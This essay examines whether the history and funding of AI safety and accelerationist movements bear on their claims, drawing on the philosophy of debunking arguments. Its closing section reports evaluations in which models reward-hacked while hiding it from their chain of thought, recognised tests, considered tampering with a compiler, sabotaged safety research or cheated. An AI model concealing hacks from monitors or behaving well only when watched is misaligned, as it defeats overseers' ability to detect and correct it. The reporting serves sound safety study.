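Andreessen acknowledges his own side's history to some extent, since his manifesto lists his intellectual heroes, including Land and Marinetti. Most of the others show little interest in their side's history. Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the administration's AI policy rests on an ideology that officials won't admit to.

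Accelerationists have wealthy backers too. According to WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman founded Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI. An argument that some people want regulation because of donors' money should apply equally to opponents backed by investors.

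The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* shows how tenuous the connections in a lineage argument can be. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. The magazine investigated two nonprofits that had helped organise the letter. Its evidence against one of their leaders, Page Hedley, includes an account on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anyone can open, and a job at a charity that Bankman-Fried's fund had supported. Another leader, Steven Adler, had worked for an institute founded by Jason Crawford, whom the magazine calls an effective altruist. Crawford is better known for progress studies, whose supporters generally want technology to advance faster.

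The same method can be applied to the magazine. Peter Thiel co-founded *The Stanford Review* in 1987 and later became a large donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Sacks wrote for the magazine as a student, worked with Thiel at PayPal and co-wrote a book with him. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* notes that Thiel and Musk both embraced and funded parts of the movement. The method would therefore connect Sacks to the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in two steps, through Thiel, which is a good reason to distrust such connections.

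Connections do matter when someone is choosing an auditor, because outsiders often can't repeat the auditor's tests. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化* reports Sacks's complaint that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is too close to Anthropic to be independent. He wants professional auditors instead, and other Trump allies favour the largest American consulting firms. Independence is a fair concern, but it applies equally to consulting firms, which earn money by helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic soon announced an outside evaluation team with one of them, Accenture, which was already its commercial partner.

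### A bundle for the critics

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has tried to label Gebru and Torres the way they labelled the movement, using the acronym "R9PRESENTATIONALism". Its 23 components, nine of which begin with P, include "postcritical", "participatory", "standpoint-theorist", "traditionalist", "natalist" and "localist".

According to the post, the bundle began in early modern Europe, when Catholic and royalist Anglican writers attacked Calvinism. Romantic reactionaries took it up in the nineteenth century, followed by literary movements looking for a way between capitalism and socialism. After the Second World War and the upheavals of 1968, it moved from the right to the left, and it took its present form in the environmental and anti-globalisation campaigns of the 1990s. The contributor thinks it underlies nearly all left-wing and academic opposition to Effective Altruism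 and AI safety. On this account, when Gebru and Torres accuse people of expecting a technological paradise, they are repeating twentieth-century arguments against Christians who thought human progress would bring the kingdom of God.

Readers disagreed about whether this was a joke. One asked if it was satire, another found the acronym absurd but the history serious, and a third thought it worked better as satire than as history. When someone else asked how to check it, the contributor admitted leaving out the sources and promised them in later posts. The contributor, who seems to have meant the history seriously, told a doubter that vocal critics of technology such as Gebru and Torres could have inherited religious assumptions without knowing it. The doubter answered that Gebru and Torres don't oppose progress or technology as such.

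The post doesn't show that Gebru or Torres inherited these ideas, since it names no person or book that either of them got the ideas from. Gebru and Torres give far better evidence for their bundle, including Bostrom's messages to the Extropians and Thiel's donations. If the post is a parody, it imitates their acronym much better than their research.

It does expose a weakness in Torres's broader definition, which counts anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies. Suppose that a person has a one in five chance of being linked to any given label, and that the links are independent of one another. With *n* labels, the chance of at least two links is:

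1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup> − n × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>n−1</sup>

This comes to about 42% for the seven labels in TESCREAL and about 96% for the 23 in R9PRESENTATIONALism. Real links cluster, so the exact figures mean little, but a longer list covers more people even when the labels are unrelated. This is also a reason not to answer every objection to TESCREAL by adding another label.

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* makes a related objection using the word "demotism", the neoreactionary term for any government that claims to rule for the people. The term groups democracy with fascism and communism, so an opponent can blame democracy for the deaths the other two caused. The example shows why putting movements under one label doesn't make each responsible for what the others did. The objection is less effective against Gebru and Torres's grouping, because the movements they chose shared members and donors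 to a degree that democrats and fascists did not.

### Eugenics among the progressives

A lineage argument against the political left has real historical support. In *Illiberal Reformers* (2016), the historian Thomas Leonard describes how American progressives who campaigned for labour laws in the early twentieth century also supported eugenics. Some wanted a minimum wage because they expected it to shut the least productive people out of work, a group in which they included many immigrants and disabled people. Someone determined to discredit Gebru could say that her demand for better pay for data workers has eugenicist ancestors.

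The charge would be unfair. Marshall Steinbaum and Bernard Weisberger pointed out in a 2017 review of Leonard's book that eugenics had supporters across the political spectrum. When the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck in 1927, progressive and conservative justices voted together, with only one dissent. Minimum wages also pass the counterfactual test. New Zealand and the Australian colony of Victoria introduced legal minimum rates in the 1890s in response to strikes and sweatshops. Objecting to paying people less than $2 an hour to read descriptions of child abuse doesn't require a theory of heredity either.

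The measurement of fairness, a central subject in AI ethics, has a more direct connection to intelligence testing. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019), by Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell (Gebru's former co-lead on Google's Ethical AI team), describes how American researchers on educational and employment tests developed mathematical definitions of fairness after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. One definition was that people who would succeed at a job should have the same chance of selection whatever group they belong to. Machine learning researchers proposed essentially the same rule in 2016, mostly unaware of the earlier work. The testing researchers had inherited their tools from Terman's generation and used them to find out whom the tests treated unfairly.

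The critics have personal ties as well. Torres once belonged to several of the movements and would have counted as a TESCREAList under their own broader definition. That past gives them first-hand knowledge of the people they criticise, and possibly some resentment. Gebru took her doctorate at Stanford, whose first president was a prominent eugenicist, but her degree is not evidence of her views on heredity.

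Arguments based on funding need the same care. An AI ethics institute might accept a grant from a foundation that paid for eugenic research in the 1920s. The people who approved that research are dead, so the grant would matter only if the foundation's current staff still chose projects on similar grounds. Moskovitz is alive and funds causes he believes in, so his grants are better evidence of influence on AI safety than the foundation's history would be of influence on AI ethics.

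### Mannheim's problem

In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim distinguished two ways of calling someone's ideas ideological. A person can accuse an opponent of disguising a particular interest, as Vance did when he suggested that companies want regulation to keep out competitors. A person can also treat an opponent's whole way of thinking as a product of social position, as Marxists did with the middle classes while exempting the workers' outlook. Mannheim thought that anyone who uses the second method consistently must also apply it to themselves.

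That creates a difficulty:

1. Social position explains every belief about society.
2. If social position explains a belief, nobody has reason to trust it.
3. The first claim is itself a belief about society.
4. So nobody has reason to trust the first claim.

Mannheim avoided this problem by rejecting the second step. He thought that people see some things and miss others because of their social position, and that they can compare what they see from different positions. He hoped intellectuals from mixed backgrounds would be unusually good at this. Critics answered that intellectuals have interests too, such as jobs, status and the approval of their funders.

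Gebru and Torres can avoid the problem because their claims cover seven movements, not all human thought. They run into it only when they use a social explanation to dismiss a belief, as when Gebru wondered if scientists fear extinction because they want to feel important. They could also adopt an idea from feminist philosophy, that people who suffer from a system often understand it better than those who run it. The idea is plausible for working conditions, which a data labeller in Nairobi knows better than an executive in San Francisco. It doesn't settle whether a future AI system would resist being switched off, because nobody has experience of one.

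Sacks faces the same difficulty, since his income as a venture capitalist gives him reasons to dislike regulation. So does the inventor of R9PRESENTATIONALism, who also identified a religious ancestor for the other side. In a reply to readers, the inventor pointed out that Richard Price, the clergyman who published Bayes's theorem after Bayes's death, hoped it would help to prove that God exists. Rationalists use the theorem constantly, so if old theology discredits Gebru and Torres, it also discredits LessWrong.

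### What "you do it too" can show

During the Cold War, Soviet officials answered American complaints about labour camps by pointing to lynchings in the South. Both the lynchings and the camps were real. The reply showed that American officials condemned abuses abroad while their country tolerated them at home, but it didn't help the prisoners or give anyone a reason to doubt that the camps existed.

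Replies to Gebru and Torres have the same limits. Even if progressives supported eugenics, Huxley was still president of the Eugenics Society, and Bostrom still wrote his email. Similarly, Sacks's silence about his own side's donors does not reduce the $1 billion that Weiss-Blatt counted.

The reply is stronger against a general rule. A critic who says that eugenicist ancestry is enough to discredit a position, but who supports minimum wages, has to explain why the two cases differ or give up either the rule or the support for minimum wages. Most people would give up the rule, and could then no longer use it against AI safety. They could still argue that particular safety researchers hold eugenicist views today, but they would need evidence from what those researchers write and do.

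## When the origin of a belief counts against it

A critic who no longer holds that bad origins always discredit a position may still think that they sometimes do. People often say that someone is Catholic only because they went to a Catholic school, or favours low taxes only because they earn a large salary, and expect this to count against the belief.

Philosophers have remarked on the origins of beliefs since at least the sixth century BC, when Xenophanes noticed that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies. He supposed that horses, if they had hands, would draw gods that looked like horses. Srinivasan (2019) points out in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that Xenophanes could be right about why the Greeks pictured their gods this way even if the gods really do look human. But it is hard to hear his explanation without trusting the Greek picture less. The philosophical question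 is whether that loss of trust is reasonable.

### The genetic fallacy

In their 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used the name "genetic fallacy" for two mistakes. One is assuming that whatever is logically simplest must have come first. Early modern writers did this when they reasoned, without historical evidence, about how the first humans must have invented language or agreed to set up a government. The other is using the history of a science, an art or an institution in place of an analysis of its structure. A history of algebra, for example, doesn't show that any of its theorems follow from its axioms.

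Most people now use "genetic fallacy" for a broader mistake, inferring that a claim is false or unsupported merely from where it came from. The usual explanation of the mistake comes from Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), which separated the "context of discovery", how someone came to think of a claim, from the "context of justification", the reasons for accepting it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010) describes the traditional view that people commit the genetic fallacy when they confuse the two.

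Reichenbach lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and wrote the book in exile in Istanbul. The Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, and Srinivasan thinks he drew the distinction to answer them. She jokes that if he was right, philosophers can learn nothing from this history. He was certainly right about the Nazis' argument. Einstein's ancestry had no bearing on the measurements that confirmed his theory's prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight.

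The standard example of a discovery with a strange origin is August Kekulé's structure for benzene. In 1865 he proposed that the molecule's six carbon atoms form a ring, and in 1890 he told an audience that he had found the structure while dozing by the fire, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Some historians doubt the story. Dreams are no guide to molecules, but chemists could test the proposal. If each carbon in the ring holds one hydrogen, replacing any one hydrogen with bromine should give the same compound. Replacing two should give exactly three compounds, which differ in how far apart the bromines sit. Chemists found one compound in the first case and three in the second. In 1929 Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays on crystals of a related compound and showed that the ring is flat, and by then the evidence for the ring did not depend on how Kekulé had thought of it.

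The origin of a belief can also count in its favour. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory caused the belief and is also a good reason for it. Srinivasan adds an extreme case in which someone gets a belief from an all-knowing god who always lies, so the belief must be false. A critic therefore does not commit a fallacy just by bringing up the origin of a belief, but does need to explain how that origin is connected, or not connected, with the truth.

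### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to supply that explanation. In the form given by Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. *Causal premise:* some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. *Epistemic premise:* that process is "off-track", meaning that it does not track the truth about such claims.
3. *Conclusion:* the person's belief is unjustified.

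A process tracks the truth when the beliefs it produces depend on the facts, as the reading on a working thermometer depends on the temperature. A painting of a thermometer that shows 20 degrees is right on some days, but nobody can learn the temperature from it.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated the argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Suppose a woman discovers that someone once slipped her this pill, and she has no other grounds for the belief. The pill would have had the same effect if Napoleon had won, so she should stop relying on the belief until she has checked it.

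When she looks it up, she will find that Napoleon lost. A debunking argument can therefore show that a belief is unjustified, but not that it is false. If the woman had decided on learning about the pill that Napoleon must have won, she would have given up a true belief for a false one, still without any evidence.

In *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, Jong and Visala note that arguments of this kind against religious belief seem at first to commit the genetic fallacy. They ask whether such arguments must commit it, and also consider versions in which the process that produces the belief tends to produce false ones. If the maker of the pill only ever planted false beliefs, the woman would have a reason to think that Napoleon won. But a critic who argues this way has to show that the process is worse than random, which is much harder than showing that it ignores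 the facts.

#### What keeps the belief in place

Kekulé came to believe in the benzene ring because of a dream, and dreams don't track the structure of molecules. Both premises seem to be true of him, yet a chemist who had read Lonsdale's results was plainly justified in believing in the ring. The causal premise therefore has to cover whatever sustains the belief now. If the woman who took the pill then spent a year reading letters from officers who fought at Waterloo, her belief would rest on the letters, even though the pill first caused it.

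This makes the premise hard to establish from history alone. A historian may know where an idea started but not why people still hold it, since those people may have tested it or heard better arguments. How they respond when the idea fails a test is more informative. The pill keeps the woman believing no matter what she reads, at least in the simplest version of the story, whereas chemists would have dropped the ring if they had found five compounds instead of three.

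An influence can also produce a belief by connecting someone to the evidence. A doctor's son may believe that antibiotics don't cure colds only because his mother told him. She learned it in training that relied on trials, so the boy's belief depends on the facts even though he has never read a trial. A critic who says the boy believes it "because of his upbringing" is correct, but that explanation leaves out the trials, so it doesn't debunk the belief.

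#### Two tests for tracking the truth

One test for the epistemic premise is whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false. The woman who took the pill fails this test, because she would have believed that Napoleon lost even if he had won. The test suits ordinary facts but works badly in mathematics and ethics, where the truths could not easily have been otherwise. For example, nobody can sensibly work out what they would believe if seven were not prime.

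Another test is whether the method that produced the belief was what philosophers call "safe", meaning that it could not easily have produced a false belief. Srinivasan thinks this is the debunker's most promising argument, but she doubts that it succeeds, using her own feminism as an example. A critic tells her that she is a feminist only because left-wing teachers taught her to be, and that with other teachers she would have believed the opposite. If her method was to believe her teachers, it was unsafe. She answers that her method was to reflect on the experiences of women, including her own, with help from feminist theory, and that people with patriarchal beliefs used a worse method.

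The critic will object that she is assuming feminism is true when she calls her method better. But the critic is also making an assumption, that her reflections contributed nothing. Srinivasan finds no neutral way to decide which description of the method is correct, and concludes that the critic risks begging the question.

Her objection is strongest in disputes about values, where the two sides may not agree on how to check a method. They can usually agree on that when the dispute is about facts. Astrologers and meteorologists both make predictions about next week, and anyone can count how many come true.

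### Cohen's choice of university

Most real influences are subtler than a pill. In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses a worry he later had about this choice. Philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by virtue of their meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who trained at Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

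Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as something that has influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. We all have beliefs shaped by such influences. These influences can't always make a belief unjustified, or hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything.

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, thought that none of them was. People with good reasons for a view still have those reasons after learning how they came to it, he argued, and can "count it as a piece of luck" that their upbringing pointed them the right way. Vavova objects that on this view people could ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. If someone learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, they should doubt it, although facts about hypnotists are not facts about Maine. (The capital is Augusta.)

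Her own view starts from an imaginary experiment. A participant watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. The evidence that pets help seems overwhelming, so the participant buys a dog for their grandmother. The experimenters then email to say that the video shown to half the participants contained hidden cues favouring one reading of the data, and that everyone who saw the cues adopted that reading and found the data compelling. They won't say who was in which group.

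The participant can't reasonably reply, "Pets do help, and I believe they do, so luckily I wasn't primed," because that reply relies on the judgement that the email has put in doubt. One of the experimenters could reasonably say the same thing. Someone might have primed the experimenter too, but the experimenter has no particular reason to think so, whereas the participant knows there is a one in two chance of having been primed.

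Vavova concludes from this that, in general, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. How far they should revise the belief depends on how likely it is that a bad influence affected them and how much it would distort their judgement.

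Under this principle, whether Cohen should have kept his belief depends on what he knew about the two schools. He thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, one school was leading its students to the wrong view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should have become less confident. But suppose he had known that Quine was so charismatic that students copied his opinions, while A. J. Ayer at Oxford was too dull for anyone to copy. Then he would have had a reason to trust Oxford's students more on this subject, and could have kept his belief.

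#### White's objections

White thinks worries like Cohen's depend on the more demanding principle that people need independent grounds for thinking they are right. He rejects this principle because it leads to a very general scepticism, since no one has grounds for trusting their senses and reasoning that don't involve using them. White concludes that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning "from within".

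Vavova agrees that the demanding principle is too strong, and replies that hers is weaker. It requires people to revise a belief only when they have a reason to think they are wrong, and the mere possibility of error is not enough. The weaker principle is better because, without it, the participant in the experiment could endorse their reasoning from within and ignore the email. It also requires the critic to find evidence of an error, which seems fair, since the critic is the one claiming there is an error.

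White also suggests that the influence itself doesn't undermine a belief, and that Cohen should instead be troubled to find that equally intelligent people disagree with him. This fits how Cohen came to worry, but not every case. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country into the same opinion, a citizen who discovered the brainwashing would have a reason to doubt the opinion even though nobody in the country disagreed.

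People often learn something troubling about where a belief came from, but not enough to justify abandoning it. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they can give someone a practical reason to inquire further. Further inquiry is often the most useful response to a doubtful origin. Cohen could have reread Quine, and the participant could ask for the data again and show it to a friend who had not seen the video.

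### What happens to the probabilities

Debunking removes support from a claim without refuting it. For example, suppose the evidence makes a claim 10% likely to be true before anyone hears what a certain community thinks. The community then endorses the claim, and its members are four times as likely to endorse a claim of this kind if it is true as if it is false.

Imagine 1,000 claims like this one, of which 100 are true. If the community endorses 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, it endorses 80 true claims and 180 false ones. About 31% of the claims it endorses are true, compared with 10% of all the claims. Its endorsement therefore roughly triples the chance that a claim is true, even though most of the claims it endorses are false.

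A historian now finds that the community would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, perhaps because its members' jobs depended on it. A community like that would endorse all 1,000 claims, and 100 of them would be true, so the probability goes back to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because the evidence that made the claim 10% likely was independent of the community.

Finally, somebody outside the community runs a test that 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones pass. Out of 100 true claims and 900 false ones, 60 true claims and 180 false ones pass, so a claim that passes is now 25% likely to be true.

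The same calculation is quicker with odds. Each step multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Evidence | Odds, true to false | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The community endorses the claim (× 4) | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| It would have done so regardless (× 1 in place of × 4) | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| An independent test succeeds (× 3) | 3 to 9 | 25% |

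The historian's discovery still matters after the test. If the endorsement had been informative, it and the test result together would have made the odds 12 to 9, a probability of 57%.

Historians seldom learn for certain that a community would have endorsed a claim whether or not it was true. If there is an even chance that it would have, and the community is otherwise as discerning as it first seemed, its endorsement is one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That raises the claim's probability from 10% to about 14%. To push it below 10%, the critic needs a process that favours falsehoods, the kind Jong and Visala consider. If a community endorsed 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones, its endorsement would lower the probability to just under 3%.

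The community's record is often the best evidence of which case applies. If its members have rejected many claims that would have suited them, they would probably have rejected this one too had the evidence been against it. The fact that the claim pleased them is much weaker evidence, since people are also pleased by things that turn out to be true.

The test counts as evidence only if its result doesn't depend on the endorsement. If the community's members run it and would have reported success whether or not the belief was true, the odds stay at 1 to 9.

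### Debunking one belief or all of them

Some debunking arguments are selective, targeting one set of beliefs and leaving others unchallenged, often the debunker's own. Peter Singer's argument about moral intuitions is an example. Most people think it right to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it would kill one. But they think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. Drawing on research by the psychologist Joshua Greene, Singer suggested that people recoil from the push because their ancestors evolved a strong reaction to violence at close quarters, long before anyone could kill by pulling a lever. He concluded that the intuition deserves little weight and that people should rely more on reasoning about consequences.

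Kahane thinks it is hard to limit arguments like this to the beliefs they target. Evolution also gave people a strong aversion to pain and a concern for their own welfare and their children's. If a belief is unjustified because evolution explains it, the belief that suffering is bad is open to the same objection, and utilitarianism depends on that belief. The philosopher Sharon Street had already extended the argument to all our values in 2006. She held that natural selection shaped them in ways that had nothing to do with tracking independent moral facts.

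Kahane adds that these arguments assume that moral truth is objective, or independent of what people value. If it did depend on what people value, evolution would have helped shape moral truth by shaping our values, so it couldn't have led our values away from that truth. Street responded by giving up objective moral truth while keeping morality.

Koon (2021) says in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking* that Street and Joyce relied on principles about justification that have since met serious challenges. Koon therefore rebuilds the argument on a different principle, that people should match their confidence to how reliable they can expect their judgement to be. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova sees a difficulty for any global version of the argument, which asks people to set aside every belief about value. People need at least a rough idea of what is valuable to find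 out whether evolution has misled them about it, so without any such beliefs they would have no way to tell whether the ones they set aside were mistaken.

#### Arguments that prove too much

A global argument from social history is even more sweeping. It treats any belief as unjustified if people hold it because of the society, institutions and money around them. This rule is very likely wrong, because it would make people unjustified in believing that washing hands prevents infection or that slavery is wrong. Nearly everyone who believes in washing hands learned it from a parent or a school, and governments and soap companies paid to spread the message. Most people who think slavery is wrong grew up among others who thought so, and many of them would have accepted slavery if they had been born in ancient Rome.

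The rule also applies to itself, a difficulty Mannheim faced too. Srinivasan shows that the subtler versions have the same weakness. The debunker needs a principle about knowledge, such as that knowledge requires a safe method. But people are much more likely to accept that principle if they have studied philosophy at Oxford in recent years. If a contingent history makes a belief unjustified, the debunker is not justified in believing the principle. This doesn't prove the debunker's conclusion false, as Srinivasan says, but it leaves the debunker unable to give anyone a reason to accept it.

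A selective argument avoids these problems if the critic can point to a fault in one particular process that processes in general don't share. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. Because both groups were reviewing the same field of research, the comparison is good independent evidence that something other than the research was driving the industry authors' conclusions.

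Barnes and Bero compared the conclusions of the industry's authors with those of other authors and found a very large difference. They did not rely on the fact that the industry's authors had a social history, since all the authors had one. An industry review that finds passive smoking harmless deserves almost no weight, because its authors would probably have written that even if passive smoking were harmful. By the same reasoning, the two industry reviews that did not reach this conclusion deserve particular attention.

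#### Believing oneself lucky

Someone who rejects a debunking argument may still have to accept what Srinivasan calls "genealogical luck". If people with other histories hold contrary beliefs and are wrong, those who are right were lucky in their upbringing or in the period they lived in. This is sometimes easy to accept. William Paley, who argued that living things must have had a designer, died in 1805, four years before Charles Darwin was born. A modern biologist can say without arrogance that Paley was unlucky, because he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence.

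It is harder to justify thinking you were lucky in your moral or religious beliefs. A Christian has little reason to expect that more evidence would convert a sincere Hindu. Srinivasan allows that people can still justifiably think themselves lucky, and she thinks this about her own feminism. But she warns that powerful people have often used a belief in their own good fortune to justify ruling others. She is more willing to accept a claim to such luck from workers who notice exploitation where their employer sees a free exchange. In this she agrees with feminist philosophers who think that people often understand a system better if they suffer from it. But almost any group can say that its position lets it see what others miss, so the claim needs independent support in each case.

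### What a belief does and whom it serves

Srinivasan argues that many critics who trace the history of an idea are trying to find out which practices it supports and whose power it protects, not to show that it is unjustified. Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) traces the praise of humility and patience to slaves' resentment of their masters. On her reading, Nietzsche's main complaint was that this morality holds back exceptional people, and he cared much less about whether it was true.

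A more recent example is the historian Samuel Moyn's work on human rights. Moyn argues that talk of human rights became prominent in the 1970s and helped to legitimise Western intervention in former colonies. He also argues that human rights require only that everyone have enough, which left room for inequality to grow enormously. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one can't blame human rights for this any more than one can blame justice or love for the state of the world. He distinguishes the principles from people's imperfect attempts to follow them.

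According to Srinivasan's reply, Moyn argued that the language of human rights succeeded partly because powerful states could use it to keep their position while appearing to serve justice. He was not blaming human rights themselves, and his argument can be right even if every person has a right not to be tortured. He wants people to stop treating human rights as the whole of global justice, which they can do without giving up their belief in those rights.

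A critique of this kind can succeed even when the belief is true, because its conclusion is about the belief's effects. An accurate map can help an army invade, and someone can want to keep it from the army without thinking it is wrong. Likewise, a warning that AI is dangerous could be correct and still help a company win contracts.

Sometimes a belief is true because people hold it. For centuries English judges accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because by marrying him she had given consent she could not withdraw. As long as the courts held this, it was an accurate statement of the law. Feminist campaigners could challenge the rule by asking who had made it and whom it protected, without showing that lawyers had misread the law. The courts abandoned it in 1991. Srinivasan calls this "worldmaking", which means changing part of the social world by changing how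 people describe it. Her main example is the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, who argues that the law of rape, although presented as neutral, describes sex as men experience it.

These critiques need evidence too, and showing who benefits from a belief is not enough. Umbrella makers benefit when people believe it will rain, but forecasters don't predict rain to help them. To show that a belief functions to serve somebody, a critic has to show that it spread or survived partly because it served them. This is easiest when someone promoted the belief on purpose and left letters or budgets that show it. Srinivasan admits that it is harder when nobody intended the effect. The critic then has to appeal to some process that favours useful beliefs, as natural selection favours useful organs, and Srinivasan leaves open what that process might be.

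Critics can also switch from one kind of argument to the other without noticing. If a drug company profits from the belief that its vaccine works, we know whom the belief serves and have a reason to check how the company ran its trials. If the company hid bad results, those trials no longer support the belief. If independent researchers got the same results as the company, its profits have no bearing on whether the vaccine works, though they may still be a reason to object to the price.

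## What lineage shows about claims of AI risk

People who warn about AI rely partly on evidence that others can check and partly on listeners' trust in their judgement or good faith. Their history matters more when listeners have to take their word for something. People on both sides of the argument about AI make five kinds of claims, which require different amounts of trust.

| Kind of claim | Example from AI safety | Example from accelerationism |
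|---|---|---|
| Observation of AI systems | A model cheated on a task and did not mention it | Newer models follow instructions better than older ones |
| Conceptual argument | Machines with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources | Many good AGIs would restrain a bad one |
| Judgement of value | Losing trillions of future people would be worse than losing everyone alive | Civilisation should grow as large as possible |
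| Expert opinion | Many AI researchers think AI could cause extinction | Verdon puts the chance of catastrophe at "zero or near zero" |
| Claim to be trusted with power | Careful people should build AGI before careless people do | Companies should set the pace without regulators |

A single warning that AI could kill everyone may combine all five. Anyone who cites its lineage against it has to say which part the lineage affects, because a debunking argument works only if whatever sustains a belief is unconnected to its truth.

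### Observations of AI systems

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that training can make the chain of thought less useful for this purpose. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any product, in which the grading had accidentally penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Google was looking for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, such as by exploiting a loophole in the tests.

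Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track actual hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

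Google also had a reassuring result. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two ways Google looks for sabotage. Researchers either put a model in simulated workplaces and have an automated auditor examine what it does, or plant opportunities for sabotage in settings based on Google's real alignment research code. In *Gram* (2026), a study of Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces, the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. In many of these cases, the model played its role or pursued its assigned goal too hard, which the researchers call overeagerness.

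Passing a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can tell the test from real work. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In one case Argon considered tampering with a compiler and reasoned that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It told itself not to, but that reason would give Google little assurance about how Argon behaves when no researcher is watching.

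Training could raise a similar problem. A model that expected training to change its goals might behave well only to avoid being changed, and would then keep those goals, whether good or bad.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, began with a grant from Open Philanthropy, so Gebru and Torres could place it in the TESCREAL bundle's network. This connection matters little when anyone can download the model being tested, because even a researcher who despises Effective Altruism can check the result. One such model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being explicitly told not to. Reuters had earlier found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or evasion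 of restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but no evidence that any agent had escaped its operators' control.

Governments can run such tests too. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) simulated a research assistant's job inside an AI company to test whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use. A follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly et al.), also started some models partway through an act of sabotage to see if they would continue.

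Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan put leading models through 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The spread suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating. Still, an agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100, if each opportunity is independent of the others.

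None of these results shows that AI will cause human extinction. Cheating on a coding task is very different from trying to seize power, let alone succeeding. A model would also need goals that persisted from task to task and abilities that people could not match, and several safeguards would have to fail together. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming cut covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% of tests. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in reassuring people, added that it had no evidence that models then in use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo and has no such interest, was similarly cautious about his own organisation's tests in TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI's Capacity for Deception* (December 2024), where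 he did not claim that the scenarios were realistic or that models could cause a catastrophe with their abilities at the time.

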